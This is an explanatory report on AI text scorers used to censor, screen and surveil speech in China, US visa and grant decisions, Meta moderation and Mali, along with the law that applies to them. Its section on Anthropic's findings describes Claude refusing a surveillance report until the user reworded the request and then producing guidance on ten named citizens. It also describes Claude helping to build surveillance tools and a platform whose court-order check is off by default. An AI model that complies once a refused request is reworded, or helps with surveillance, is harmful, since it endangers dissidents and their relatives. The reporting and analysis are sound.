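Baidu's system can keep a flagged post out of feeds and search results before anyone reads it, and the writer may not find out. Weibo began hiding some posts from other users as early as 2012, while making it look to the writers as if their posts had gone through. Published accounts seldom distinguish what a language model removed from what a keyword filter or a person removed, so the share that scorers removed is unknown.

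Batke and Edelson cite a 2021 study by Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller, which found that platforms decide which users to report to the government based more on the author's influence and the number of people sharing a post than on its subject. A popular account's complaint about drains could reach officials, while the same complaint from an unknown resident might disappear. Baidu says it has worked with the police on more than 100 criminal cases, but the tools involved focus on fraud and cybercrime rather than political speech.

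A platform that has an author's registration details can identify the author without a model. On foreign sites, officials may have to identify a pseudonymous writer before they can add the name to a list like the one in Anthropic's second case. Anthropic doesn't report whether police acted against any of the ten people on that list.

The best account of an arrest comes from the user in OpenAI's February case, who described police detaining and interrogating a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. The account doesn't show how the police found the tweet, which a scorer, an officer or an informer might have flagged. Monitoring can also come after punishment, as when Warming High-Tech tracked Li Wenliang's name in the days after the police had punished him.

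Pressure can extend to people who wrote nothing. The same user described officers making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In another case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them and circulated the pictures online as if members of the public had made the posters.

Anthropic describes a related plan in an operation against Uyghurs in Syria, which it attributes with low confidence to a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator used Claude to turn chat messages into profiles of people who might be open to recruitment, and looked for those with family still in Xinjiang. Those relatives can be used as leverage only if security officers in China can reach them, and Anthropic doesn't report that any did. Pundyk and colleagues note that the cases do not prove that any of this reconnaissance led to physical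 attacks. But in their earlier interviews with people facing such threats from abroad, some said they had censored themselves or left activism.

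## How do democratic governments and online platforms use scorers to act on speech?

US officials have used AI to help decide which visas to cancel and which research grants to end, and Meta is handing much of the moderation on Facebook and Instagram to language models. The grant terminations are by far the best documented of the three, because people who lost their funding sued and a judge made the government produce its records.

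### Screening visa holders

In March 2025 the State Department launched "Catch and Revoke", an effort to cancel the visas of foreigners who appear to support Hamas or other groups that the US lists as terrorist organisations. The effort includes AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, according to senior officials cited in Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025). The law firm Jackson Lewis counted about 300 revoked visas by April 2025 in *‘Catch and Revoke’ Program Takes Off*, and described AI tools that flag people for further investigation.

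The written criterion is broader than support for Hamas. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS directive instructs consular officers to review all visa applicants social media* describes a State Department directive of 25 March 2025. The directive covers sympathy for terrorist organisations and hostility towards US citizens or US culture, which it defines to include the government, institutions and founding principles. If a foreign student had written the flood post, an officer could treat calling an elected mayor a crook as hostility to a US institution.

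Under the directive, consular officers decide whether to refuse a visa, and they can start the process of revoking one if new information emerges later. A person therefore makes the formal decision, but how much that person relies on the AI is unknown.

Officials have said they use AI, but none of these accounts names the tool or gives its error rates. The tool could be a language model with a written criterion, an older classifier or little more than a keyword search. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group) describes the programme's full scope as unclear.

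The error rates would matter greatly if the screening grew. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that since 2019 the State Department has collected social media usernames from nearly all of the 15 million people who apply for visas each year. A scorer with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 150,000 of them a year. Nothing published shows that the department runs AI on all these accounts. The March 2025 instructions required its fraud unit to check only certain student and exchange visitors.

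Three labour unions have sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security over the monitoring. According to FedScoop's *State, DHS sued by union groups over AI-fueled surveillance programs*, the suit concerns visa holders and permanent residents with ties to universities. The *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), which EFF helped bring on the unions' behalf, alleges that the government uses AI for "viewpoint-based surveillance" to intimidate and silence noncitizens who are lawfully in the country. The government describes its policy as law enforcement. An official quoted in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, warned that students who break US law face "visa denial or revocation, and deportation".

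The unions' best evidence so far is about the effect on their members rather than the software. In a survey that EFF describes, members reported changing what they posted, most often their criticism of the Trump administration. Many avoided rallies or being publicly identified with their union, and one decided not to report stolen wages. The members most worried about surveillance may have been the most likely to answer, so the survey is a poor measure of how common such fear is. But it suggests that even an inaccurate scorer can silence people if they believe someone is using it on them.

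In April and May 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the unions had standing, meaning a harm of their own that allows them to sue (Law360, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*). Congress does not appear to have settled the matter either. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still urging it to stop federally funded police from using AI to score the sentiment of whole populations' posts. The group's *Stop the Chill* (2026) notes that such monitoring has not been confined to one side of politics. In 2021 the Postal Service used AI-enabled tools to track right-leaning accounts discussing protests against lockdowns. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement sought contractors to sort social media sentiment into positive, neutral and negative, which has no obvious connection to breaking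 the law.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, books and museums. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how two employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, chose which grants to cancel.

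NEH staff had already rated grants awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or no connection to subjects the new president opposed, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of the DOGE employees, Justin Fox, then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI and later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

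This prompt would produce a lot of false positives with almost any model. "Relate at all" sets about the lowest possible threshold, there is no rubric to say what counts, and the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict. These are some of the projects that ChatGPT labelled as DEI:

| Project | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
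| Digitising Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares cultural heritage |
| Publishing the surviving laws of ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
| A history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes | The industry influenced city officials |

ChatGPT also gave the label to a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs. McMahon suggests that Fox's repeated requests may have led ChatGPT to produce the reasons he wanted for canceling grants. That is possible if its input included his earlier requests, but the wording of the prompt is enough to explain many of the mistakes.

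DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants as related to DEI. The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings, so that figure does not measure ChatGPT's output alone. A "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40 awarded under President Biden. Roughly 420 of the cancelled grants therefore had no DEI label, and a grant without the label still had about a nine in ten chance of being cancelled.

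People were involved at every stage, but McMahon found no evidence that either DOGE employee meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's answers. The government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with a "Yes" and kept the grant. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, wrote that DOGE should spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that the decision was DOGE's. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. The two employees rejected his recommendation.

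The people who lost grants knew even less. The termination letter that McMahon reproduces cites the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. When the grantees sued, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed how it had chosen which grants to terminate. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more, including the evidence about ChatGPT.

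In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and that officials had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to withdraw the letters, but did not order it to pay the money immediately.

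A more accurate scorer would not have changed the result. McMahon accepted that some of the labels made some sense, such as the one on a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust, but still held that cancelling those grants was unlawful. The government had selected projects for the views it thought they expressed, and a better prompt would have made that selection more thorough.

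### Meta's AI reviewers

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. They judge content against Meta's published Community Standards, which did not change. Meta presented the systems mainly as a way to catch scams and other severe violations, and promised to deploy each one only after it consistently outperformed existing methods.

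Language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report from June 2026. Meta wanted to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives a similar figure for the present share, but his headline describes the goal as a cut in staff. Staff numbers might fall by less than 90%, since the remaining reviews could be slower and need more people.

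Meta first used Google's Gemini, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the training material included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Training on such decisions can teach a model how people apply a vague rule, but also their prejudices.

One insider complained that the models still removed harmless posts or hid them without telling the author, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta replied that in tests since March its models had made 13% fewer errors than people while finding 10% more violations. Both claims could be true. If human reviewers got 5% of decisions wrong, 13% fewer errors would leave the models wrong about 4.4% of the time, which is still a lot of posts on a platform of Meta's size. Platforms may also review more posts when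 review is cheaper. If the models examined twice as many posts as people had, total errors would rise by 74%, even though each decision was more likely to be right.

The gains appear to be larger in some areas. Meta reports that in an early test the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. Scams and solicitations often have recognisable features, but judging a satirical post about a politician may require context that the model doesn't have. Meta's figures therefore give less reason for confidence in how the AI handles political speech, and none of them measures how often appeals succeed.

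There is still a good case for using scorers on this scale. Facebook and Instagram carry billions of pieces of content, more than people could read even if Meta hired many more reviewers. A model can apply the same instructions to every post, while thousands of contractors will interpret a rule differently. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and its new ones work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, though scorers can be much weaker in some languages than in others.

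Protecting moderators may be the most persuasive argument for automated scoring. People who review graphic violence or child abuse all day can suffer for it, and no one has established that a model can. But people still have to prepare some of the training data, and automation that spares these workers the material also takes away their income. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites a 2023 *Time* investigation that found Kenyan contractors had earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme material for an earlier ChatGPT model. It also reports that more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost their jobs when Meta ended a contract in February 2026.

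Meta says people will keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Users can appeal when an ordinary post is removed, and Meta says they will find it easier to see why it was removed. Early in the Covid pandemic, EFF asked platforms to make automated moderation transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), the group accepts that the automation is permanent, which makes the other two requests more important.

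### How different is this from censorship?

Four questions help to compare these uses with the censorship of social media in China.

| Question | US visas | Humanities grants | Meta | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criterion public? | In part | The policy was, the prompt wasn't | Yes | Rarely in full |
| Is the speech lawful? | Often | Yes | Sometimes | Often not, under Chinese law |
| Can the person learn of the decision and appeal? | They learn the outcome, but perhaps not the cause | They learned the cause only by suing | Yes for removals, less clear for hidden posts | Often not |
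| Does a human decide? | Officially | In name | In the most serious cases | Often |

Meta does best on the first question because its rules are public. But when a model applies a rule, reading the rule doesn't fully show what it will cover. The executive orders against DEI were also public, but readers would not have guessed from the text that they covered the Boston Pops.

The second question separates a scam from a complaint about the government, but a state can get around it by making the complaint illegal, as China often does. Lawfulness is a useful test only where the law protects criticism. It also applies differently to companies, because the First Amendment restricts the US government and leaves Meta free to remove lawful posts. Revoking a student's visa calls for a much higher threshold than removing an author from Meta's platforms, because the student may have to leave the country,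 while the author can publish elsewhere, though perhaps to far fewer readers.

Hiding a post is harder to challenge than deleting it, because people can't appeal a decision they don't know about. If Meta's models hide harmless posts without notice, the people who wrote them are in the same position as Weibo users whose posts seem to have gone through. In the grants case, the people affected at least knew their money had stopped, and they could sue the government in a court willing to rule against it.

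Chinese platforms employ large numbers of human reviewers, and people signed off on every cancelled grant, so it is more useful to ask how often humans overrule the scorer than whether a human decides. If 90% of a scorer's flags are correct, a careful reviewer who checks 1,000 of them should reject about 100. A reviewer who rejects none is probably not checking. An agency or platform could publish how often its reviewers reject flags without revealing anything about the people it flagged.

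## What limits the use of scorers against dissidents?

Scorers miss irony, misread slang and name the wrong authors. The argument that they are therefore too unreliable to threaten dissidents much depends on these mistakes being both frequent and harmful to the censor. If they are, a censor should use scorers sparingly.

The first premise is true of much political speech today, but error rates can fall quickly, as they did for detectors of AI writing between 2023 and 2026. If inaccuracy protects dissidents, that protection weakens as models improve.

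The second premise depends on how bad the censor considers each kind of mistake. A censor who thinks that missing one organiser is as bad as silencing 99 harmless people should silence anyone with more than a 1% chance of being an organiser. The harm to the 99 doesn't affect this decision unless they can hold the censor accountable. A wrongly flagged writer can lose an account, a job or a visa even when the responsible official faces no consequences for the mistake.

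In at least one case, Chinese censors apparently accepted blocking harmless messages in order to suppress a political joke. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, describes it in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. In September 2025, microphones at a parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about "immortality". The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague, and a second user got the same result when testing the phrase. Law doesn't establish whether a language model or a simple word filter blocked it. Either way, a block on such a common phrase would also stop people discussing myths or fantasy novels.

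### Coded language and scarce examples

Law mainly argues that repression makes censorship software worse. People who fear punishment keep quiet or write in code, using puns, euphemisms and words that sound like the banned ones. The censor then has fewer examples of open dissent to train the software on, so it gets worse at telling forbidden posts from permitted ones. A paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". It reports that censorship AI was less accurate where repression was greater, and worse in crises.

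A censor could import examples from X or Facebook, where people write more freely. Law thinks this would only partly help, because political slang on Weibo differs from that on foreign sites. He cites simulations in which the extra data did not make up for the gap. Foreign workers who labelled posts for the censor would also miss many of the cultural references.

This problem is more serious for a trained classifier than for a scorer that follows instructions. Once a reviewer works out what a new pun means, somebody can add it to the scorer's prompt, so coded language probably protects writers only for a while. A code that confuses the censor will also confuse many of the readers the writer wants to reach.

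Law advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the state can't collect their coded posts for training. But plain criticism is the easiest kind for a scorer to find, and a long public record makes a writer easier to identify. The advice is therefore better suited to people who already criticise the government under their own names than to people hiding their identity.

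### The cost of choosing a threshold

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that a scorer's mistakes harm the government that uses it. A low threshold flags harmless people, who may then turn against the government, while a high one lets real opponents organise. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that neither more data nor better engineering will remove it.

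In China this choice has become a bureaucratic matter. Since March 2022 the internet regulator has required major platforms to register recommendation systems that could affect public opinion, and to update the filing when the systems change. Beijing judges local officials on how well they prevent protests and petitions, which gives them a reason to flag people broadly and to manipulate the figures they report. After a backlash, Beijing loosens the controls until the next sensitive moment. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash".

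Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. After nearly three years of strict controls, protests broke out across the country in November 2022. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the restrictions.

The example is weaker evidence about text scorers, partly because economic strain also pushed Beijing to end the lockdowns. Hiding a post also does much less harm than confining people to their homes, and the writer may not notice it, so a million hidden posts might cause less anger than one sealed apartment block. False positives probably restrain a government more when it visibly punishes many people over flagged posts than when it only hides the posts.

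The dilemma also shrinks as scorers improve, even if it never goes away, because a better scorer can flag fewer harmless posts without missing more opponents.

Law agrees with Anastasopoulos and Lian that citizens adapt to censorship, that more data won't fully fix its errors, and that the blank-paper protests exposed a weakness. Law puts more weight on the shortage of examples and the cost of human reviewers, and better models could ease both. Even much better models wouldn't remove the threshold problem, though it would matter less.

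### Who reads the flags and acts on them?

Chinese platforms still have people make the final decision in ambiguous cases, and Law sees the cost of employing them as another limit. He cites an estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, about 12% more than its official military spending. That figure covers public security in general, so it is a poor measure of spending on censorship. Law considers it unclear whether AI has reduced the total.

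He expects the risk of overload to grow during unrest. In the earlier example of a platform with 100 million posts a day, 109 reviewers could check every flag when 0.1% of posts criticised the government. If unrest raised that share to 5%, the scorer would flag 5.45 million posts a day, and checking them all would take 545 reviewers. But about 83% of the flags would be correct, up from 8%. The platform could delete every flagged post without review and remove no more harmless posts than if it did so on an ordinary day. Unrest is therefore a problem for the censor mainly if new slogans get past the scorer or the platform insists on human checks.

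Punishing dissidents also requires people. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), Lian argues that a state that detects dissent may still fail to punish it, because the people who carry out orders can shirk, disobey or defect. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) describes how this protection could weaken. He and Bruce Schneier argue that AI could let autocrats replace some of their subordinates or watch them more closely, for example by flagging a change in a local official's spending. A scorer can't make an arrest, but it already does part of the work of a human censor, who might have let a neighbour's complaint through.

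### Fear without accuracy

People who believe that a scorer checks every post may stop criticising the government even if the scorer works poorly or doesn't exist. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Anastasopoulos says in the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* that much of AI's real power for authoritarian leaders comes from the perception that it sees everything.

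A scorer's mistakes can make this fear worse. If a scorer flags 90% of critical posts and 1% of harmless ones, someone who switches from political criticism to football cuts the risk of being flagged from 90% to 1% per post. If it flags 60% of critical posts and 40% of harmless ones, the same switch only cuts the risk to 40%, and the safe choice is to post nothing. An inaccurate scorer could therefore silence people who never meant to criticise anyone. It could also make some critics more outspoken, since people who expect punishment whatever they write have less reason to hold back.

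Some evidence suggests that people censor themselves. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises earlier interviews in which the Citizen Lab researchers found that digital threats from abroad caused fear and isolation and led people to withdraw from advocacy. The American union members who worried about visa screening also reported changing what they posted. Neither finding separates fear of AI from fear of surveillance in general.

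Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest that democracy advocates should explain how these systems work and where they fail, and support people the systems wrongly target. This could reduce needless fear, but the information has to stay current. Someone who hears this year that scorers can't recognize irony might rely on irony for protection next year, when a newer model can recognize it.

### What one provider refused

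A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and ban users. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the most detailed account of how well these measures worked against state surveillance.

| Operation | What Claude refused | What it did anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Covert interrogation and fake personas on a large scale | Profiled vulnerable people, drafted recruitment messages and translated replies |
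| "Stability maintenance" in China | A weekly report, at first | Produced guidance on ten named citizens after the user reworded the request |
| Iranian surveillance units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Helped build many of the surveillance tools |

The Iranian case suggests that Claude refused more reliably when a request stated its harmful purpose. One tool in that case, a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times utility, harvested people's identities from social networks, but much of the work on such a tool looks like ordinary programming. A request to score articles for political sensitivity can likewise look like political science, since researchers use the same method to study speeches and campaign adverts. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the three linked Chinese operations. In one of them, Claude complied over many sessions without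 intervention.

Anthropic banned the accounts in every surveillance case, including 16 in the Iranian one. It banned the S2T profiling platform while the project was still a pilot, which may have prevented harm. A ban stops an account's future requests, but the user keeps any reports, profiles and software already produced. Banned users can also return. Some users in the report hid their location with VPNs. Anthropic found an unrelated operation, which mass-produced political tweets in Kenya, through a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform.

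Nobody outside the company can tell what share of such misuse it catches, since the report lists only the operations it found.

### Models on the user's own machines

Refusals and bans don't work on a downloaded model. Because the model is a file on the user's computer, its developer doesn't see the requests and has no account to ban, and the user can retrain the model not to refuse.

Anthropic's case from Mali involves both kinds of model. One person, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to design and program Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It collects text messages and calls, flags people who use encryption or VPNs, and infers secret meetings. A language model can write a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. That model runs on local machines, so Anthropic's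 ban interrupted the consultant's design work but did not affect the platform.

Malian law requires a court order for some surveillance records. The software's designer worked around this by turning off the check for a court order by default in the component that writes the dossiers, so the law did little to restrain the software.

Lakana 360 does far more than score text, and Anthropic doesn't report what happened to the people in Lakana 360's dossiers. A text scorer would be easier to run locally. Anyone can download Qwen 2.5 72B, which did well at ranking campaign adverts by negativity in tests by Licht and colleagues. A security service with a suitable computer doesn't need a commercial provider's permission to use the model to score criticism of the government.

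Local models can also protect dissidents. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13* points out that these models let people use AI without exposing their activity to an authoritarian government. A writer could use one to disguise their style without sending the draft to anyone. Ending new downloads would remove some of this protection, while governments would keep the copies they already have.

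### What the Citizen Lab researchers propose

In their October 2026 commentary, Pundyk and colleagues ask AI companies to treat transnational repression, in which governments silence critics abroad, as a separate category of misuse. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* summarises proposals in three areas:

- **Disclosure and notice.** Companies would report cases in a standard form, since outsiders can't currently compare them. They would also warn the people targeted. Google and Apple already warn their own users about state-backed attacks, but someone profiled with Claude may never have used it. The researchers therefore recommend notices to whole communities, in languages their members understand.
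- **Detection and refusal.** Companies would look for a combination of social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of vulnerabilities and guesses about political leanings, instead of relying on obvious keywords.
- **Evidence.** Companies would keep detailed records of incidents, including who was probably responsible, for later lawsuits and criminal investigations. The researchers acknowledge that what a company should keep depends on local law and is disputed.

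Looking for combinations of tasks is sensible because each task can seem harmless by itself. But journalists and human rights researchers also combine these tasks, and repressive users are rare, so a person would have to check the flags. An agency could also divide the work among several accounts or companies to avoid being flagged.

A vague warning to a whole diaspora could spread the same fear as the surveillance, so warnings would need to include practical advice. Records of an incident could contain the victims' names and profiles, and a leak would put the victims in danger again.

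The proposals are based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI had publicly responded by 8 November.

### What the law reaches

The EU's Digital Services Act gives writers the most direct help. If a company ran the town's message board in an EU country and hid the flood post, it would have to tell the author which rule or law the post broke, whether it had used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. The same duty applies when a platform deletes or demotes a post. Platforms, except small firms, must accept free complaints for at least six months and can't leave the decisions on them entirely to software. They must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error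 rates. An author can take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision isn't binding.

These duties would make it harder to enforce a secret rule against criticising the mayor. But the company could still give a false reason, such as a ban on insults. It would also owe no explanation to authors whose contact details it didn't have, possibly including the anonymous author of the flood post. The Act also leaves the definition of illegal speech to other laws, so calling a mayor a crook could be illegal in one EU country and lawful in another. In 2021, for example, Germany tightened its law on insulting politicians and made clear that it covers local ones.

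The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of social scoring and bans using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It also bans inferring people's political opinions from biometric data such as their faces, but not from what they write. The Act classes police profiling during criminal investigations as high-risk and requires safeguards such as human oversight and record-keeping. Ordinary moderation of posts is not on the high-risk list. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and governments often treat dissent as a matter of national security. It also doesn't stop a European company from exporting a system that it could not sell in the EU.

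In the US, the First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's own choices about which posts to show can be protected speech. But the Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing views on their behalf. The judge in the humanities grants case also refused to let the government blame ChatGPT.

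US law gives much weaker protection against surveillance that silences people through fear. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over army surveillance of civilians merely because its existence discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a more concrete harm. The unions challenging the visa screening face a similar obstacle. A government might therefore use a scorer to silence people without causing a harm that a court will recognise. Foreign critics living abroad generally can't invoke the First Amendment.

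None of these laws binds a state that censors its own people by law. When Weibo hides a post in China to comply with Chinese rules, a European regulator can't order it to restore the post there. A right to reasons also helps little when the reason is that the government has outlawed the criticism. Critics who have moved abroad have access to better courts but still struggle to hold their home government responsible. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) attributes this to state immunity, territorial limits on courts' powers and geopolitical interests. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* warns that repressive governments can even use Interpol and cybercrime treaties to obtain information about dissidents in other countries.

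The Digital Services Act can still help critics on platforms that operate in Europe. It requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file clearly unfounded ones. Chinese operators claimed to have used thousands of complaints against Hui Bo, the critic whose account X restricted. But a police unit with enough fake accounts could spread its complaints across them so that no single account filed enough to trigger the rule.
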